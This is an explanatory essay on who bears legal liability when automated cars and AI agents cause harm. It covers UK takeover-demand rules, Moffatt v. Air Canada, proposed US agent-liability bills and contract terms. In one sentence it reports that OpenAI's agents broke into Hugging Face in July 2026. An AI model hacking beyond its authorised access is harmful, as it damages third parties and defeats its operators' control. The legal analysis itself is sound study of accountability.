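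The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also requires the government to set standards for these demands, as far as is reasonably practicable:

- Anyone who could legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, must be able to notice the demand.
- The person must have enough time to prepare and take control.
- The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime.
- It must give a further alert when the time runs out.
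- It must deal safely with a person who doesn't take over.

If the car fails to deal safely with the person's lack of response and this leads to an offence, the person keeps the immunity even though the deadline has passed. They normally have to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no deadline had expired, so they will need reliable records of when the car issued its demand. If they claim that the car failed in this way, they need only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

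Standards like those for asking a driver to take over an automated car would suit confirmation prompts. An agent that proposed deleting a folder would have to make its request easy to notice, give the person time to check for a second copy, and keep the files if nobody answered. But a person who approves the request immediately returns control to the agent, whereas a driver who takes over keeps control of the car.

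The immunity wouldn't have protected the safety driver in Tempe. Under the British Act, a car isn't travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, and that was her job. The Act therefore protects people who are allowed to stop watching the road, but not those who have to watch for rare failures.

The same distinction may affect compensation. Since September 2026, passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis that carry a safety driver. A 2018 law allows people injured by a self-driving car to claim from its insurer without necessarily proving that anyone was negligent. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (Anthony Gold, 2026) says that the safety driver's presence appears to exclude such claims. If this is right, an injured pedestrian would find it harder to get compensation because the taxi had a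 safety driver, even though the driver makes the taxi safer.

Nobody can rely on the new immunity yet, because the government can't authorise any vehicles until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* says the draft still needs this approval. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) forecasts wider deployment from 2027.

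### Companies that blame the machine

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. According to Dickinson Wright, the tribunal rejected this and held the airline to what the chatbot had said. Even if an employee had approved the answer, that probably wouldn't have helped the airline, because employers normally have to pay for mistakes their employees make at work. The couple could likewise claim against the studio, and the form the assistant signed would matter mainly between him and his employer.

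Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore can't easily claim that its software was acting for itself.

Hacking laws are harder to apply because they generally require someone to have known about the intrusion or intended it. This became a political issue after OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent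 could hack.

The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright published its article on 9 November 2026. The bill is separate from the similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The developer's liability would depend on what it knew and could have prevented, so a customer's approval wouldn't obviously excuse a missing safeguard. A record of careful checks might show that the operator wasn't reckless, but a "yes" to a prompt about breaking into a server would show that it knew what the agent was about to do.

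Having a person approve every action may not be a realistic safeguard. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents often act too fast and in too great a volume for detailed human supervision (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). If so, "reasonable safeguards" would have to include automatic checks and limits on what agents can access.

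At the same hearing, Hawley argued that developers should answer for faulty agents as other manufacturers do for faulty products. He and Senator Dick Durbin have also introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would allow product liability claims under federal law when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Some courts already allow such claims. Dickinson Wright cites a 2025 case in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed.

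Under product liability law, the couple could argue that a prompt calling a folder a "spare copy" was defective if the agent had compared only names and sizes. The developer would reply that its manual gave a warning and that the studio had hidden the location of the second copy. A court could accept part of each argument, as the jury did in Benavides v. Tesla.

### Terms that make the customer responsible

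Contracts can shift the loss again. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Such a clause normally binds only the developer and its customer. If the studio's developer used it, the couple could still bring any legal claim they had against the developer. The clause would mainly stop the studio from recovering its losses from the developer, including anything it had to pay the couple.

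There is a good case for making customers bear some losses. The studio decides which disks the agent can reach and whether to keep backups. A backup that costs $200 a year and avoids $2,000 in expected losses is worth making, but the studio would have less reason to make it if the developer paid for every lost file.

However, "solely" also covers mistakes that only the developer can prevent. Suppose the developer could spend $1 million to make its agent compare the contents of files, which would reduce expected losses by $500 for each of 10,000 customers, or $5 million in total. Customers can't make this change themselves. If the developer bears none of those losses, it saves $1 million by leaving the agent as it is, unless enough customers notice and go elsewhere.

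A narrower clause could make customers responsible only for actions they had approved. The developer could then shift more losses onto them by adding confirmation prompts, even if nobody could use the prompts to catch a mistake, so the clause might look fairer than it is.

### Control or the last click

| Device | What the result depends on | What it mainly follows |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Whether the supplier made effective oversight possible | Control over the design |
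| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Whether the automated result was decisive | Control over the decision |
| US error-correction rule | Whether the customer had a chance to correct the error | The last click, once the chance was there |
| Britain's immunity for drivers | Whether the time for taking over had run out | Control, if the demand met the standards |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Whose chatbot gave the answer | Control over the service |
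| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | Recklessness, knowledge and reasonable safeguards | Control over the agent |
| "Solely responsible" terms | What the contract says | Neither |

A rule that assigns the loss to whoever clicked last can still be fair if that person has the information needed to spot the mistake. The customer ordering albums knows the right number, so a clear confirmation screen lets them catch a wrong one. The assistant at the studio doesn't know whether a second copy exists, and his click isn't evidence that he could have found out, so a law that treated him like the customer would be fair only to the shop.

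If the couple won compensation, the studio or its insurer would probably pay it, whatever the assistant had clicked, though he might lose his job. Individuals are more exposed in criminal law, as the Tempe driver was, because an employer can pay damages for an employee's mistake but can't take on the employee's criminal sentence.
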